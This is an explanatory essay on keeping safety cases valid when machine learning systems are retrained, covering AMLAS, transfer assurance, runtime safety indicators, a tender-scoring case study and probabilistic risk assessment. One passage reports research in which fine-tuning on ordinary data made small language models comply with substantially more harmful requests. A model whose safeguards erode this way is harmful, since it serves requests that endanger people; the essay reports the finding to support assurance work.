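# Safety cases for machine learning systems that are retrained and updated

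## What a safety case is and why an update can invalidate it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and military aircraft write safety cases, and regulators or senior managers read them before deciding whether to let the system run. Companies that build self-driving cars now write them too, and developers of general-purpose AI models have become interested in them.

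Safety cases are hard to apply to machine learning systems because the systems keep changing. A training procedure adjusts a model's parameters, often millions or billions of numbers, until its outputs match a set of examples well enough. Owners repeat the procedure when they get new data or find a better method. One fixed set of parameters and settings is a *version*, and any retraining or change of settings creates a new one. The tests behind a safety case were run on one version, and it is unclear how much they show about the version that replaces it.

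### Claim, argument and evidence

Many writers start from a definition in a UK defence standard. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), the Ministry of Defence's guidance for its equipment projects, repeats this definition, under which a safety case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and must show that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A safety case for a radar on a ship therefore no longer applies if the radar is moved to a truck. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds that reviewers should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise, and that the argument must concern an outcome, so a list of good practices the developer followed is not a safety case.

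*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three usual terms for the parts of a safety case. A *claim* is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object, an *argument* is the rule that connects the claim to what supports it, and *evidence* is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test result.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) builds its method around the example of a road-sign detector. A camera in a self-driving car sends video frames to a model, which draws a box around each sign and labels it. The driving software uses the labels when it sets speed and braking. Suppose the developer claims that the detector will almost never cause the car to speed by misreading a 30 mph sign as 60. The evidence, with numbers invented for illustration,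 is a test in which version 7 of the detector misread four of 20,000 photographs of 30 mph signs as 60. The argument has to connect that result to the claim about the car. The developer might argue that nobody used the photographs in training, that they show the same mix of weather, light and damaged signs that the cars meet, and that the driving software checks each reading against a digital map, which catches most of the remaining mistakes.

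Each clause of that argument can fail separately. The clause about weather and light concerns the *operational profile*, the mix of cases a system meets in real use. The *error rate*, the share of cases in real use on which a version gives a wrong output, depends on this mix, so a test on a different mix does not measure it. Paterson and colleagues make the general point that such arguments hold only while their stated context holds.

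### From rules to arguments

Safety law once consisted mostly of specific instructions. The American Steamboat Act of 1852, for example, required a pressure test for boilers and a safety valve, and an inspector could check for both. Such rules work for hazards that are already understood. Britain's nuclear industry started writing safety cases for its designs after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. In 1972 an official committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, with regulators setting goals and leaving the methods open. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and the public inquiry recommended goal-based safety cases for the whole offshore industry. Reportable accidents there fell by more than 75 percent within a decade, though this comparison cannot separate the effect of safety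 cases from that of other changes offshore. *Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) also includes the Clapham rail disaster among the accidents that led to this change in approach. The industries involved already had safety standards, often prescriptive codes, but in Kelly's account they lacked a systematic look at their own hazards and a way of explaining it to a regulator.

Safety documents came first, and engineers added explicit arguments to them later because of computers. In the late 1970s, British engineers were considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for safety functions, including emergency shutdown. They found no good way to fit software into a narrative account of a plant, so they began to require an argument that explained how the evidence met the goals.

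Safety cases have not replaced rulebooks everywhere, and civil aviation still relies largely on lists of objectives. Its 1993 guidelines for airborne software set 66 objectives for the most critical programs, and the 2011 revision mentions an assurance case (the same idea, extended beyond safety) as one way to justify a method that departs from them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases give false assurance, and note that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think they do.

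The standard cautionary example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. In a speech, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who had led the inquiry, said that contractors had produced a safety case in 2004 and 2005 that amounted to a large volume of paperwork. Meanwhile, the air force had been flying the aircraft much harder, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and had kept postponing the ageing fleet's retirement. The risk had changed even though nobody had redesigned the aircraft.

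### What counts as a change

ASEMS lists events that should trigger a revision of a safety case. Besides modifications to the equipment, these include a new role or operating environment, use beyond the original design life, and information from accidents. Learning systems need their own list because some changes are unique to them, and the changes vary considerably in how far their effects extend.

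Changing the decision threshold creates a new version of the system, but it is the mildest kind of update. Suppose a lender's model estimates each applicant's probability of default, and the lender rejects everyone above 10 percent. If the lender lowers the threshold to 8 percent, the outcome changes only for applicants who score between 8 and 10 percent, and the lender can list them. Recalibration also creates a new version and is nearly as mild. It adjusts each score with a function so that, for example, about 8 percent of applicants scored at 8 percent default. If the function always rises with the score, the ranking of applicants doesn't change, and any evidence about the ranking still holds.

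Scheduled retraining runs the same code on newer data and changes all the parameters at once. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of examples, often to suit a particular business. It can also change behaviour unrelated to that specialism. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small language models on ordinary question-and-answer data that contained no safety-related questions, then gave them 440 harmful requests. In every case the fine-tuned models complied with substantially more requests than the originals had. When the researchers fine-tuned one model on its own answers to the same questions, compliance rose far less, which suggests that the new content caused the harm, not the process of fine-tuning. Continuous online learning changes the parameters as cases arrive.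 Each batch of cases produces a new version, which may be replaced before anyone could finish testing it.

A supplier can change a system even when its owner changes nothing. Many applications send their requests to a language model that another company hosts. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that the host can change the model's parameters, safety policies or serving machinery behind the same address, whereas ordinary software components carry version numbers and developers test and explicitly adopt them. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers queried 189 such services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months, recording the probabilities each model gave for a single next word or word-fragment. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 services. A shift in probabilities need not mean worse answers, but 34 of the 37 involved models with published parameters,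 which customers might expect to be the most stable. One provider, asked about a suspected change, replied that it makes changes regularly. A dated label offers limited protection, since *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes services whose configuration drifts while the label stays the same and the provider still regards the model as unchanged. *Silent Updates* (2026) concludes that the model named in a compliance document may not be the one answering requests.

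Finally, a model's error rate can change without an update if the mix of cases it handles changes. The overall error rate is the sum of *w* × *e* over the types of case, where *w* is the fraction of cases belonging to a type and *e* is the fraction of those cases the model gets wrong. Suppose the sign detector misreads 0.2 percent of signs by day and 2 percent by night. With a tenth of its driving at night, its error rate is 0.38 percent. If the operator starts a night delivery service and half the driving happens after dark, the rate rises to 1.1 percent. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) groups this kind of drift with silent supplier updates, because to the operator both look like an unannounced change to the model. But a supplier update calls for fresh evidence about the new version, while drift calls for fresh evidence about the old version on the new mix of cases.

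### Why retraining differs from a patch

When programmers patch ordinary software, they know which lines changed. They can see which functions call those lines, rerun the tests that cover them, and leave alone the parts that execute the same instructions as before. Patches do cause unexpected failures in distant code, but programmers can trace them. The effects of retraining a neural network can't be traced this way, because each parameter contributes to the outputs for a great many inputs, and training adjusts the parameters together to lower the average error without holding any individual answer fixed. Engineers call this entanglement. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) cites entanglement and "undeclared consumers", who rely on a model's output without telling its owner, as reasons why the effect of retraining one component is hard to bound.

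A new version can be better on average and still break things that worked. A case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong is a *new error*, or in the research literature a "negative flip". Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for new errors in six updates of small open-weight language models. Average accuracy rose in all six, by between 4 and 29 percentage points. On a standard set of programming tasks, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 problems, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those, or at least 8 percent in every update. Three of the six updates were minor releases, such as Meta's Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, and they also introduced new errors.

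On multiple-choice questions, the new errors were concentrated among answers the old version had been unsure of. On the programming tasks, the old version's confidence was little better than chance at predicting which correct answers the update would turn wrong, which is a harder result for anyone maintaining a safety case. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that, in extreme cases, updated image classifiers misclassify images that the old version had classified correctly with high confidence, and that new errors are most likely when the update adds categories. A carmaker adds a category when it retrains its detector to recognise a newly introduced sign.

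When the developer retrains the detector and puts version 8 into the cars, the claim about speeding stays the same, and parts of the argument survive, since the map check still works and the photographs still resemble the roads. But the figure of four misread photographs in 20,000 was measured on version 7. Lee and colleagues contrast such updates with aircraft software, which they describe as frozen after certification, and conclude that updates to AI systems "invalidate static evidence". That is too strong if it means the old result is now useless, because a detector built from the same code and mostly the same data is likely to resemble its predecessor. How much weight that resemblance deserves is a statistical question. The developer can no longer quote the old number as a measurement of the new version, though, and a better validation score does not change that. Sunaryono (2026), in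 *BRIDGE*, simulated the common practice of accepting any update that scores higher on validation data, and found that between 12.5 and 25.6 percent of the accepted updates were no improvement on data set aside from the start. Repairing the argument has to begin with the minimum record-keeping that *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes, which is a record of which checks ran on which versions and a rule that marks dependent checks as stale when a version changes.

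### Certifying a version and certifying a pipeline

The data, code and procedure that produce each version make up the *training pipeline*. Running the same pipeline twice produces two different models, because training involves chance, such as in the order of the examples or the random numbers it starts from. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, one model got a harmfulness score of 0.73 and another 0.82, though some of that gap came from randomness in the models' answers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), where the answers contained no randomness, the variation between training runs was still about twice the usual sampling error bar.

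People use "the error rate" for two different quantities. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, write Err<sub>XY</sub> for the error of the model fitted on the actual training data, and Err for the average of Err<sub>XY</sub> over all training sets of the same size that could have been drawn from the same population. They point out that someone deploying a specific model mostly wants Err<sub>XY</sub>, while a researcher comparing methods may want Err. A safety case normally needs Err<sub>XY</sub> too, because each car runs one particular version of the model. Suppose a pipeline produces ten versions, nine with an error rate of 0.5 percent and one with 5.5 percent. The average is 1 percent, so the pipeline meets a claim of "no more than 1 percent" even though cars running the tenth version have 5.5 times that error rate.

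Cross-validation, a routine way to estimate a model's error, can measure the average error of a training method rather than the error of the particular model it produced. It trains on most of the data, tests on the rest, and rotates until every part has served as the test. Bates and colleagues proved that for ordinary linear regression with fixed input features, the resulting estimate is statistically independent of the final model's error. A fresh test of the finished version avoids the problem. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how engineers at Waymo, the robotaxi company, ran a candidate software release through a set of simulated collision scenarios and compared the results with acceptance criteria before starting driverless operation in a given area.

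Certifying the pipeline makes sense when new versions arrive too fast to test each one, or when a regulator is asked to approve future updates in advance. The claim then has to cover the spread of versions, for instance that at most one in a thousand exceeds the limit, because an average can hide a bad version. It also has to assume that the population stays the same, because Err averages over training sets drawn from one unchanging population. Scheduled retraining tends to break that assumption, since owners often retrain because the population has changed.

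Even two versions with the same error rate can make errors on different people. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) collects research on models that are almost equally accurate but give conflicting predictions about the same person. How often this happens varies by case. Singh and Castillo (2026) found in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that there can be many similarly accurate models for predicting reoffending without severe disagreement about individual prisoners.

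### Error rate, harm and materiality

A lower error rate does not guarantee less harm. If version 7 of the detector misreads 1 percent of signs, mostly reading 60 as 50, and version 8 misreads 0.8 percent but more often reads 30 as 60, the update has made the car more dangerous. In lending, *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) found that models retrained on different small samples often had similar accuracy, while the gap between groups in selection rates varied much more. Harm depends on which errors occur and on what the surrounding system does with them. *Materiality* is a further judgement about whether an error, a model or a change is large or important enough to alter decisions or require action. It depends partly on *exposure*, the amount of money or number of decisions that rest on the model's output. The same misreading may matter little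 in ten test cars with engineers at the wheel but justify a recall in a fleet of a million, and banks, auditors and regulators have had to set numerical thresholds for materiality.

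## Repairing the argument after retraining

When version 8 of the sign detector replaces version 7, somebody has to review the old safety case and decide which parts are still valid. The University of York's method for machine learning safety cases, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), provides the most detailed inventory to work from. Paterson and colleagues divide the method into six stages, each ending with a set of documents and an argument linking them to the claim. So far it mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples.

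### Which evidence survives

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with stop signs. In the scoping stage, engineers describe the car, the roads and the detector's job, and set requirements that would apply to any technology. The detector must correctly detect a stop sign on the planned path in 95 percent of the frames where the sign is within 80 metres. False detections must occur in less than 1 percent of frames, and the detector must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. In the requirements stage, the engineers turn these requirements into a target that a training team can measure, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to signs. Mean average precision is a score that combines missed signs, false alarms and errors of position.

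The data stage produces three sets of images: one for training, one for the team's own tests, and a verification set that the team must keep out of development. It also produces a record of how people collected and labelled the images. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the engineers remove signs that British roads don't have. They also add synthetic images because too few of the real ones show heavy rain. The learning stage produces the model, a log of design decisions and the team's own test results. In the verification stage, testers run the chosen model on the verification set. Where they can, they also prove mathematically that small disturbances, such as light fog, will not change its output. In the deployment stage, engineers record their assumptions about the hardware and the roads, test the model on the car's own computer and set up monitoring.

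Paterson and colleagues do not sort these documents by whether they outlive a retraining, but a simple test deals with most of them. A document carries over if it describes the task, the car or the roads. It lapses if it describes one set of parameters or one set of training images. For a routine retraining, with newer images but the same design, cars and country, the test gives this result:

| Stage | Carries over | Engineers must produce again |
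|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Descriptions of system and environment; safety requirements | Nothing |
| Requirements | Measurable targets | Check that a model meeting the targets also meets the safety requirements |
| Data | Data requirements; verification set, if still unseen and still realistic | Checks on the new training images |
| Learning | Reasons for the design | The model; internal test results; reasons for picking this model over its rivals |
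| Verification | Justification of the verification set | All test results and all proofs |
| Deployment | Hardware check; integration test plan | Integration test results; settings of the monitors |

The entry for requirements is needed even though the targets have not changed, because version 8 could reach a score of 0.90 and still fail the 95 percent requirement that the score is supposed to stand for. This could happen if it raised fewer false alarms than version 7 but missed more signs. Testing every version directly against the original three requirements avoids this problem.

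The verification set is the most valuable item that can survive retraining, and the easiest to spoil. If a developer trains five candidates and ships the one that does best on the verification set, that model's score will overstate its performance on the road, because the set was used to select it. Retraining invalidates proofs completely, because each one applies only to particular parameters. A program can redo them, but Paterson and colleagues note that such proofs do not yet scale to the large networks common in industry.

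Most of the right-hand column costs computer time. The main exception is the new training images, which people have to label and check.

### Transfer assurance

In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023), Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues say that developers currently have to repeat the full assessment and write a new safety case after any retraining, however small. The York group wants the effort to be proportionate to the change. They model their approach on transfer learning, in which a developer keeps most of a trained network fixed and retrains only some of its layers.

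The process starts while engineers are writing the first safety case. They search its evidence, assumptions and stated context for conditions that would undermine the argument if they changed. For each one, they design a monitor and record why it exists. For example, if a speech recogniser was trained only on adult voices, it needs a monitor that detects other voices. Monitors are harder to design when nobody knows the right answer during operation, but other information can help. Satellite positioning can show that a car is on a British motorway, where a 30 mph sign is unlikely, so a reading of "30" is probably a mistake.

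A trigger from a monitor, or from a developer who wants a better model, then starts the second phase. People manually assess the impact and write a report on how the change affects the safety case. They may decide not to retrain and instead, for example, ban the system from operating in the conditions that set off the monitor. If they do retrain, they plan the retraining and reassessment together to disturb as little of the argument as possible. They then repeat only the affected parts of AMLAS and rebuild the monitors.

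Picardi and colleagues give the example of a classifier with an accuracy of 0.87 whose developers assume it encounters a certain class of object once in 10 hours of operation. The risk depends on how often it encounters the object and how bad a misclassification would be. If accuracy means the share of encounters that the classifier gets right, it gets 13 percent wrong, which is 0.013 errors per hour, or about one every 77 hours. A monitor counts how often the classifier reports the class. If the object starts turning up every 5 hours, errors come about every 38 hours, even though the model and its accuracy have not changed.

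The monitor needs time to detect the doubling. In 100 hours it should count about 10 reports at the assumed rate and 20 at the doubled rate. If encounters are independent, a trigger set at 16 reports would give a false alarm in about 5 percent of 100-hour periods and would catch the doubling about 84 percent of the time. The system would therefore run for about 100 hours at twice the accepted risk before anyone found out.

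Retraining also disrupts the monitor, because the monitor counts the classifier's reports rather than the objects themselves. A new version may report the class more often because it misses fewer objects or raises more false alarms, so the count can rise even when the number of objects stays the same. Developers therefore need a new expected count for each version as well as a new accuracy figure.

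Partial reassessment is the weakest step in the process. Picardi and colleagues make a sound argument about data: if the retraining adds a small batch of newly labelled images, there is little reason to check the old labels again. But they also suggest that new assurance work on the frozen parts of the network may be unnecessary. Frozen layers compute the same intermediate values as before, so evidence about those values still holds. The claims in a safety case, though, are mostly about outputs, and every output now passes through the retrained layers, even for signs that the old version handled well. Freezing layers may make version 8 behave more like version 7, but the developer still has to rerun the tests on every kind of sign to check whether it does. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for partially assuring a model that learns in increments. They also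 give no guidance on when to gather new data, when to relabel old data and when to restrict the system's use.

### Finding what a change has broken

Picardi and colleagues leave the impact assessment to human judgement. Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, try to automate part of it. Their system is a driverless factory vehicle that uses a camera for emergency braking. A vehicle that is safe on one shop floor may be unsafe on another with narrower corridors or faster robots. Engineers draw its safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and evidence and assumptions at the ends of the branches. Assessing a change then means checking which evidence and assumptions still hold.

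Cheng and colleagues do two things to make that check searchable. They turn each piece of evidence into a measured quantity or a logical formula, so that a program can work out whether it is true, and they label it with tags in a database. One claim in their example is that false alarms affect only performance, not safety. That is true only if nothing runs into the back of a vehicle that brakes for no reason. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

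*If d(t) ≥ B, and the model raises a false alarm at time t that the combined sensors also report, then d(t′) > 0 for every t′ from t to t + T.*

Here *d* is the distance to whatever is following, *B* is the follower's maximum braking distance, and *T* is the longest time the front vehicle needs to stop. The tags include "rear-agent", "braking distance" and "false positive". Suppose the factory buys heavier tugs that take longer to stop. An engineer searches for "braking distance", the database returns this formula, and the program finds that the usual following distance is now shorter than *B*. The guarantee no longer applies, and the display marks the evidence in red. Other changes pass the same check, such as a camera that processes more frames per second, which lets the vehicle react sooner and stop in a shorter distance.

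If all the evidence still holds, the engineer only has to update the stored values, although Cheng and colleagues advise repeating some tests in case the argument had gaps. If some evidence fails, the team tries to restore it, for example by collecting more data. Some changes, such as replacing a detector that draws boxes with one that labels every pixel, alter the kinds of mistake the model can make, and people then have to rework the argument itself.

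Cheng and colleagues built a prototype but did not measure how often a search misses something. It can miss anything that nobody tagged. The method is also less useful for retraining than for a change of tug. A new tug affects a few tagged items, but retraining affects every item that depends on the model's output, so the search would return the whole perception branch of the tree. After retraining, the formulas are more useful than the tags because a program can recompute every metric for version 8 overnight, and people need to look only at the ones that fail.

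Later work has automated more of this process, mostly for software that does not learn. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) expresses the safety argument in formal logic so that a program can identify which parts a change to the system's design has undermined. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that found safety-case maintenance largely manual, costly and error-prone. Their tool redraws the argument whenever the results of a verification program change, and they demonstrate it on a hypothetical robot that inspects a nuclear store. They also describe a procedure for system updates that sorts claims into valid, invalid and uncertain and ranks the repairs by cost and importance, but they have so far implemented only the pre-deployment part of the framework.

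### Safety performance indicators

Analysis before release can't catch everything, so several groups attach measurements from real operation to the safety case. A *safety performance indicator* is a quantity measured in operation whose value shows whether a claim still holds. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, gave the idea its current form for self-driving cars, in which each indicator has a threshold and belongs to a particular claim. Some indicators, such as accident counts, change only after harm has happened, while others, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, can give earlier warning.

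NASA's Ames Research Center has worked on updating safety arguments for aircraft. In a dynamic assurance case, live measurements feed into the argument and the risk assessment. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, contrast this with the traditional view that a safety argument should rarely need updating, since an update after operation begins implies that the argument was wrong from the start. If tests showed an event *m* times in *N* runs, the engineers expect it *k* × *m*/*N* times in the next *k* runs. If it occurs more often than that, they recalculate the probability from all the runs and work out how this affects the risk of an accident. For example, after two events in 1,000 test runs, they expect one in the next 500. If three occur, the estimate rises from 0.2 percent to 5 in 1,500, or 0.33 percent. The software also colours the claims, and under the strict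 rule a red claim turns the claim above it red.

In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) give an example in which an aircraft taxis along a runway while a neural network estimates its position from camera images. One safeguard disengages the network when its estimates go wrong. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests (75 percent). The operator later relaxes it to get aircraft off the runway sooner, and it fails in 4 of the next 10 operations, which lowers the combined success rate to 30 in 42 (71 percent). After a similar update for obscured runway markings, the estimated probability of leaving the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. That is 1.49 times the approved level, but the risk stays in the same broad category of the standard risk matrix. If the operator then relaxes the emergency braking too, the probability reaches 24 in 100,000,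 about 15 times the approved level. Each step might look harmless to someone who tracked only the risk categories, or only whether accidents had occurred.

Two features of this calculation matter for retrained models. The safeguard worked in only 60 percent of the operations after the change, but the estimate is 71 percent because the 32 tests from before the operator altered it still count in full. A developer who adds version 8's results to version 7's in the same way counts tests of the old version as if they were tests of the new one. The threshold is also too tight for so few operations. Denney and Pai allow two failures in 10, but a safeguard that still worked exactly 75 percent of the time would exceed that limit in 47 percent of periods of 10 operations.

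*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) reports tests of an indicator attached to a learned detector of traffic cones in a driving simulator. Before deployment, the detector had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.7 percent. In operation, the software counts good frames, *r*, and bad frames, *s*, 10 frames at a time. It assigns *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2) to belief in the claim, *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) to disbelief and 2/(*r* + *s* + 2) to uncertainty. Ten good frames give 0.83, 0 and 0.17, and three bad frames out of 10 give 0.58, 0.25 and 0.17. The software merges these numbers with the existing confidence in the claim, then applies an extra penalty for violations, so it reacts to them faster than an ordinary statistical update would. In the simulated drives, confidence dropped as soon as the detector missed several cones, probably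 because they were hiding one another, and recovered slowly afterwards. A short night drive left considerable uncertainty.

The result shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not that the confidence figure is right. A frame counts as bad only if the detector misses at least half of the cones within range, and a frame with no cones counts as good. A detector that missed 40 percent of the cones in every frame would therefore steadily raise confidence in the claim from its starting value of 95.7 percent, as would an hour of driving on a road with no cones. The experiment also relies on the simulator's record of where the cones are, which a real car does not have. Herd and Heinemann suggest using a lasting drop in confidence to trigger retraining, but they never retrain the model, so the experiment does not address how much confidence a retrained model should start with.

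How to repair a safety argument after retraining is still an open question. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), on automated vehicles, treats a violated indicator as a possible sign that the argument needs updating, and says that no system should ever operate under an invalid argument. Developers would therefore have to finish repairing the argument before putting a retrained version in any car. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) says researchers still need to develop principled rules for how new evidence should strengthen or cancel existing claims.

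### The continuous-evolution pattern and the tender case

Lee and colleagues' continuous-evolution pattern is a ready-made argument that a system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. Three arguments support this claim: the developer followed a formal change procedure, with a way to go back to the old version; the new version shows no statistically significant degradation from the old one on safety tests; and the performance indicators stay within limits that the developer set in advance. Timestamps and an approval record tie each result to a version.

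The argument depends mostly on the comparison, because following a procedure does not show that the outcome is safe, and the indicators provide little evidence until the new version has been running for a while. As worded, the comparison is too easy to pass. With few test cases, almost no difference is statistically significant, so a developer who tests less is more likely to find "no significant degradation". A stricter rule sets a *non-inferiority margin*, the amount by which the new version may be worse and still be accepted, and requires the developer to show that any loss is smaller. Lee and colleagues use such a margin in another of their patterns, which is for systems with no agreed right answers and is the one they apply in their case study.

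The case is a pilot in government procurement. Two people normally score each tender, and the pilot replaces one of them with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, which gets the tender and the scoring rules in its prompt. There is no known correct score, so Lee and colleagues compare how often the two reviewers are inconsistent with each other. On 200 synthetic tenders, the rate was 3.0 percent for two humans and 2.8 percent for a human and the model. They set an acceptance threshold of 5 percent and conclude that the new process is safe to adopt.

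In 200 tenders, 3.0 percent is six cases and 2.8 percent is 5.6. The second figure can't be a count of tenders, so the rates may be averages over smaller units, such as the criteria within each tender. The difference of 0.2 percentage points amounts to less than half a tender. If each tender counts as one independent observation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3.5 points better to 3.1 points worse. The data are therefore compatible with a new process that is inconsistent at most half as often as the old one, and with one that is inconsistent twice as often. The researchers would have needed around 3,600 tenders for each arrangement to show with reasonable reliability that the rate had not risen by more than one point.

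Lee and colleagues define the threshold as a limit on the new inconsistency rate minus the old one, but they apply it by comparing the new rate alone, 2.8 percent, with 5 percent. This ignores the human reviewers, so the model would still pass if two humans were inconsistent only 0.5 percent of the time, although inconsistency would then be more than five times as common with the model. The result is also close once sampling error is included. Five inconsistent tenders in 200 give a 95 percent upper bound of 5.2 percent by the standard exact method, and six give 5.8 percent, both over the limit. A common approximation puts the bound for 2.8 percent at 4.7 percent, just under it.

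The difference passes the test as defined, because its upper bound is about 2.6 points, well below the five-point margin. But with a baseline of 3 percent, that margin would allow a process that was inconsistent 8 percent of the time, so passing is weak evidence that the new process is as good as the old one.

Agreement is also a limited stand-in for quality. A model and a human who share a bias towards well-known suppliers will agree and both be wrong. Lee and colleagues define risk across nine dimensions, including fairness, security and privacy, but calculate a difference only for inconsistency. If OpenAI changes the model behind the service, none of these figures will describe the reviewer then in use. The continuous-evolution pattern is meant for that situation, but the case study does not test it.

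### Paperwork that confirms what people already believe

The tender case illustrates a broader worry about safety cases. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking people to argue that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, because they look for supporting evidence and stop when they find it. She thought safety analysis should try to show how the system could be unsafe.

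The Nimrod Review, the 2009 report of the British inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan, is the strongest evidence for this view. The review traced the accident to three modifications: a hot-air duct fitted around 1969, an extension of that duct about ten years later, and a permanent in-flight refuelling system added around 1989. Together these made it possible for escaped fuel to reach a very hot surface. The safety case was the best chance to notice this, because its purpose was to examine the aircraft's hazards one by one, but it missed this one. The main contractor handed it over with roughly 40 percent of the hazards still marked as open and another 30 percent unclassified. According to the review, the people involved treated the work as a form-filling exercise because they assumed the aircraft was safe after 30 years of successful flying.

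A developer who retrains a model every month may make the same mistake, assuming that because version 7 has a good record and version 8 comes out of the same pipeline, the safety case needs only a new version number and fresh test results. Software that redraws the argument automatically after every update could make this worse, because nobody would have to read the argument. Lee and colleagues also expect language models to help draft safety cases, although they note that such drafts are often inaccurate and lack traceable evidence unless people review them.

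Defenders of safety cases reply that these are failures of bad safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, accept that a badly made case can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic rubber stamp. They trace the problem to the habit of writing cases at the end of development to justify a release, which they find in much of the recent work on general-purpose AI. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it passed tests at the end. They want the safety case to begin with the design, grow out of a running log of hazards, and continue until the system retires. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout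 development.

This reply fits the Nimrod in one respect, since the aircraft's safety case was written decades after its design. It is less convincing as an answer to Leveson. People can update a safety case throughout a system's life and still fill it with reasons why the system is safe. Requiring them to keep it up to date does not require them to look for hazards like the Nimrod's hot duct.

A more direct answer is to build the search for failure into the argument. Herd and Heinemann describe earlier work by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, in which engineers write down how each claim could turn out to be false in operation, decide what evidence would show it, and monitor for that evidence. They also describe a proposal by Ratiu and colleagues to add indicators that check the other indicators, in case the monitoring itself is at fault. For the sign detector, the engineers would start from the possibility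 that version 8 reads some 30 mph signs as 60, and look for those signs before release. The method still depends on someone thinking of the right failure, and retraining can introduce failures that version 7 never had.

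## Calculating how much risk a change adds

A list of possible failures does not show which ones matter most, or whether an update has made them more frequent. *Probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA) lists accident sequences, gives each a frequency and a consequence, and adds up the resulting risks. American nuclear operators use it to judge modifications by calculating the plant's risk before and after. The difference is the risk that the change adds. In principle, a developer can do the same with successive versions of a model.

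### From a failed part to an accident

An assessment starts with *initiating events*, disturbances that could lead to an accident if the safeguards fail. At a nuclear plant, one such event is losing electricity from the grid. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel keeps producing heat, and the pumps that cool it need power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grid fails once in 20 years and that the plant has two emergency diesel generators, either of which can run the pumps. If both generators fail, the crew restores power in time nine times out of ten.

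An *event tree* starts from the initiating event and branches at each safeguard into success and failure. On the dangerous path here, the grid fails, both generators fail and the crew is too late. Analysts calculate the frequency of this path by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each later step, given the steps before it.

A *fault tree* gives the probability at a branch. It works backwards from a failure, such as "no emergency power", to its possible causes, and joins them with AND and OR. The plant has no emergency power if generator A fails AND generator B fails. Generator A fails if its battery is flat OR its fuel line is blocked OR somebody left it switched off after maintenance. If each generator fails on 1 percent of occasions, and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. The whole sequence has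 a frequency of 0.05 × 0.0001 × 0.1, which is 5 in 10 million per year.

The failures are unlikely to be independent, though. In a *common-cause failure*, one cause disables several parts at once. A bad delivery of fuel can stop both generators, and so can a technician who makes the same mistake on each. A simple model divides each generator's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect both. If 5 percent of failures are shared, the probability that both generators fail is

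0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.00059,

which is almost six times the figure for independent failures. The frequency of the sequence rises to about 3 in a million per year. A third generator of the same type would cut this by only about 15 percent, because a shared cause would stop that one too.

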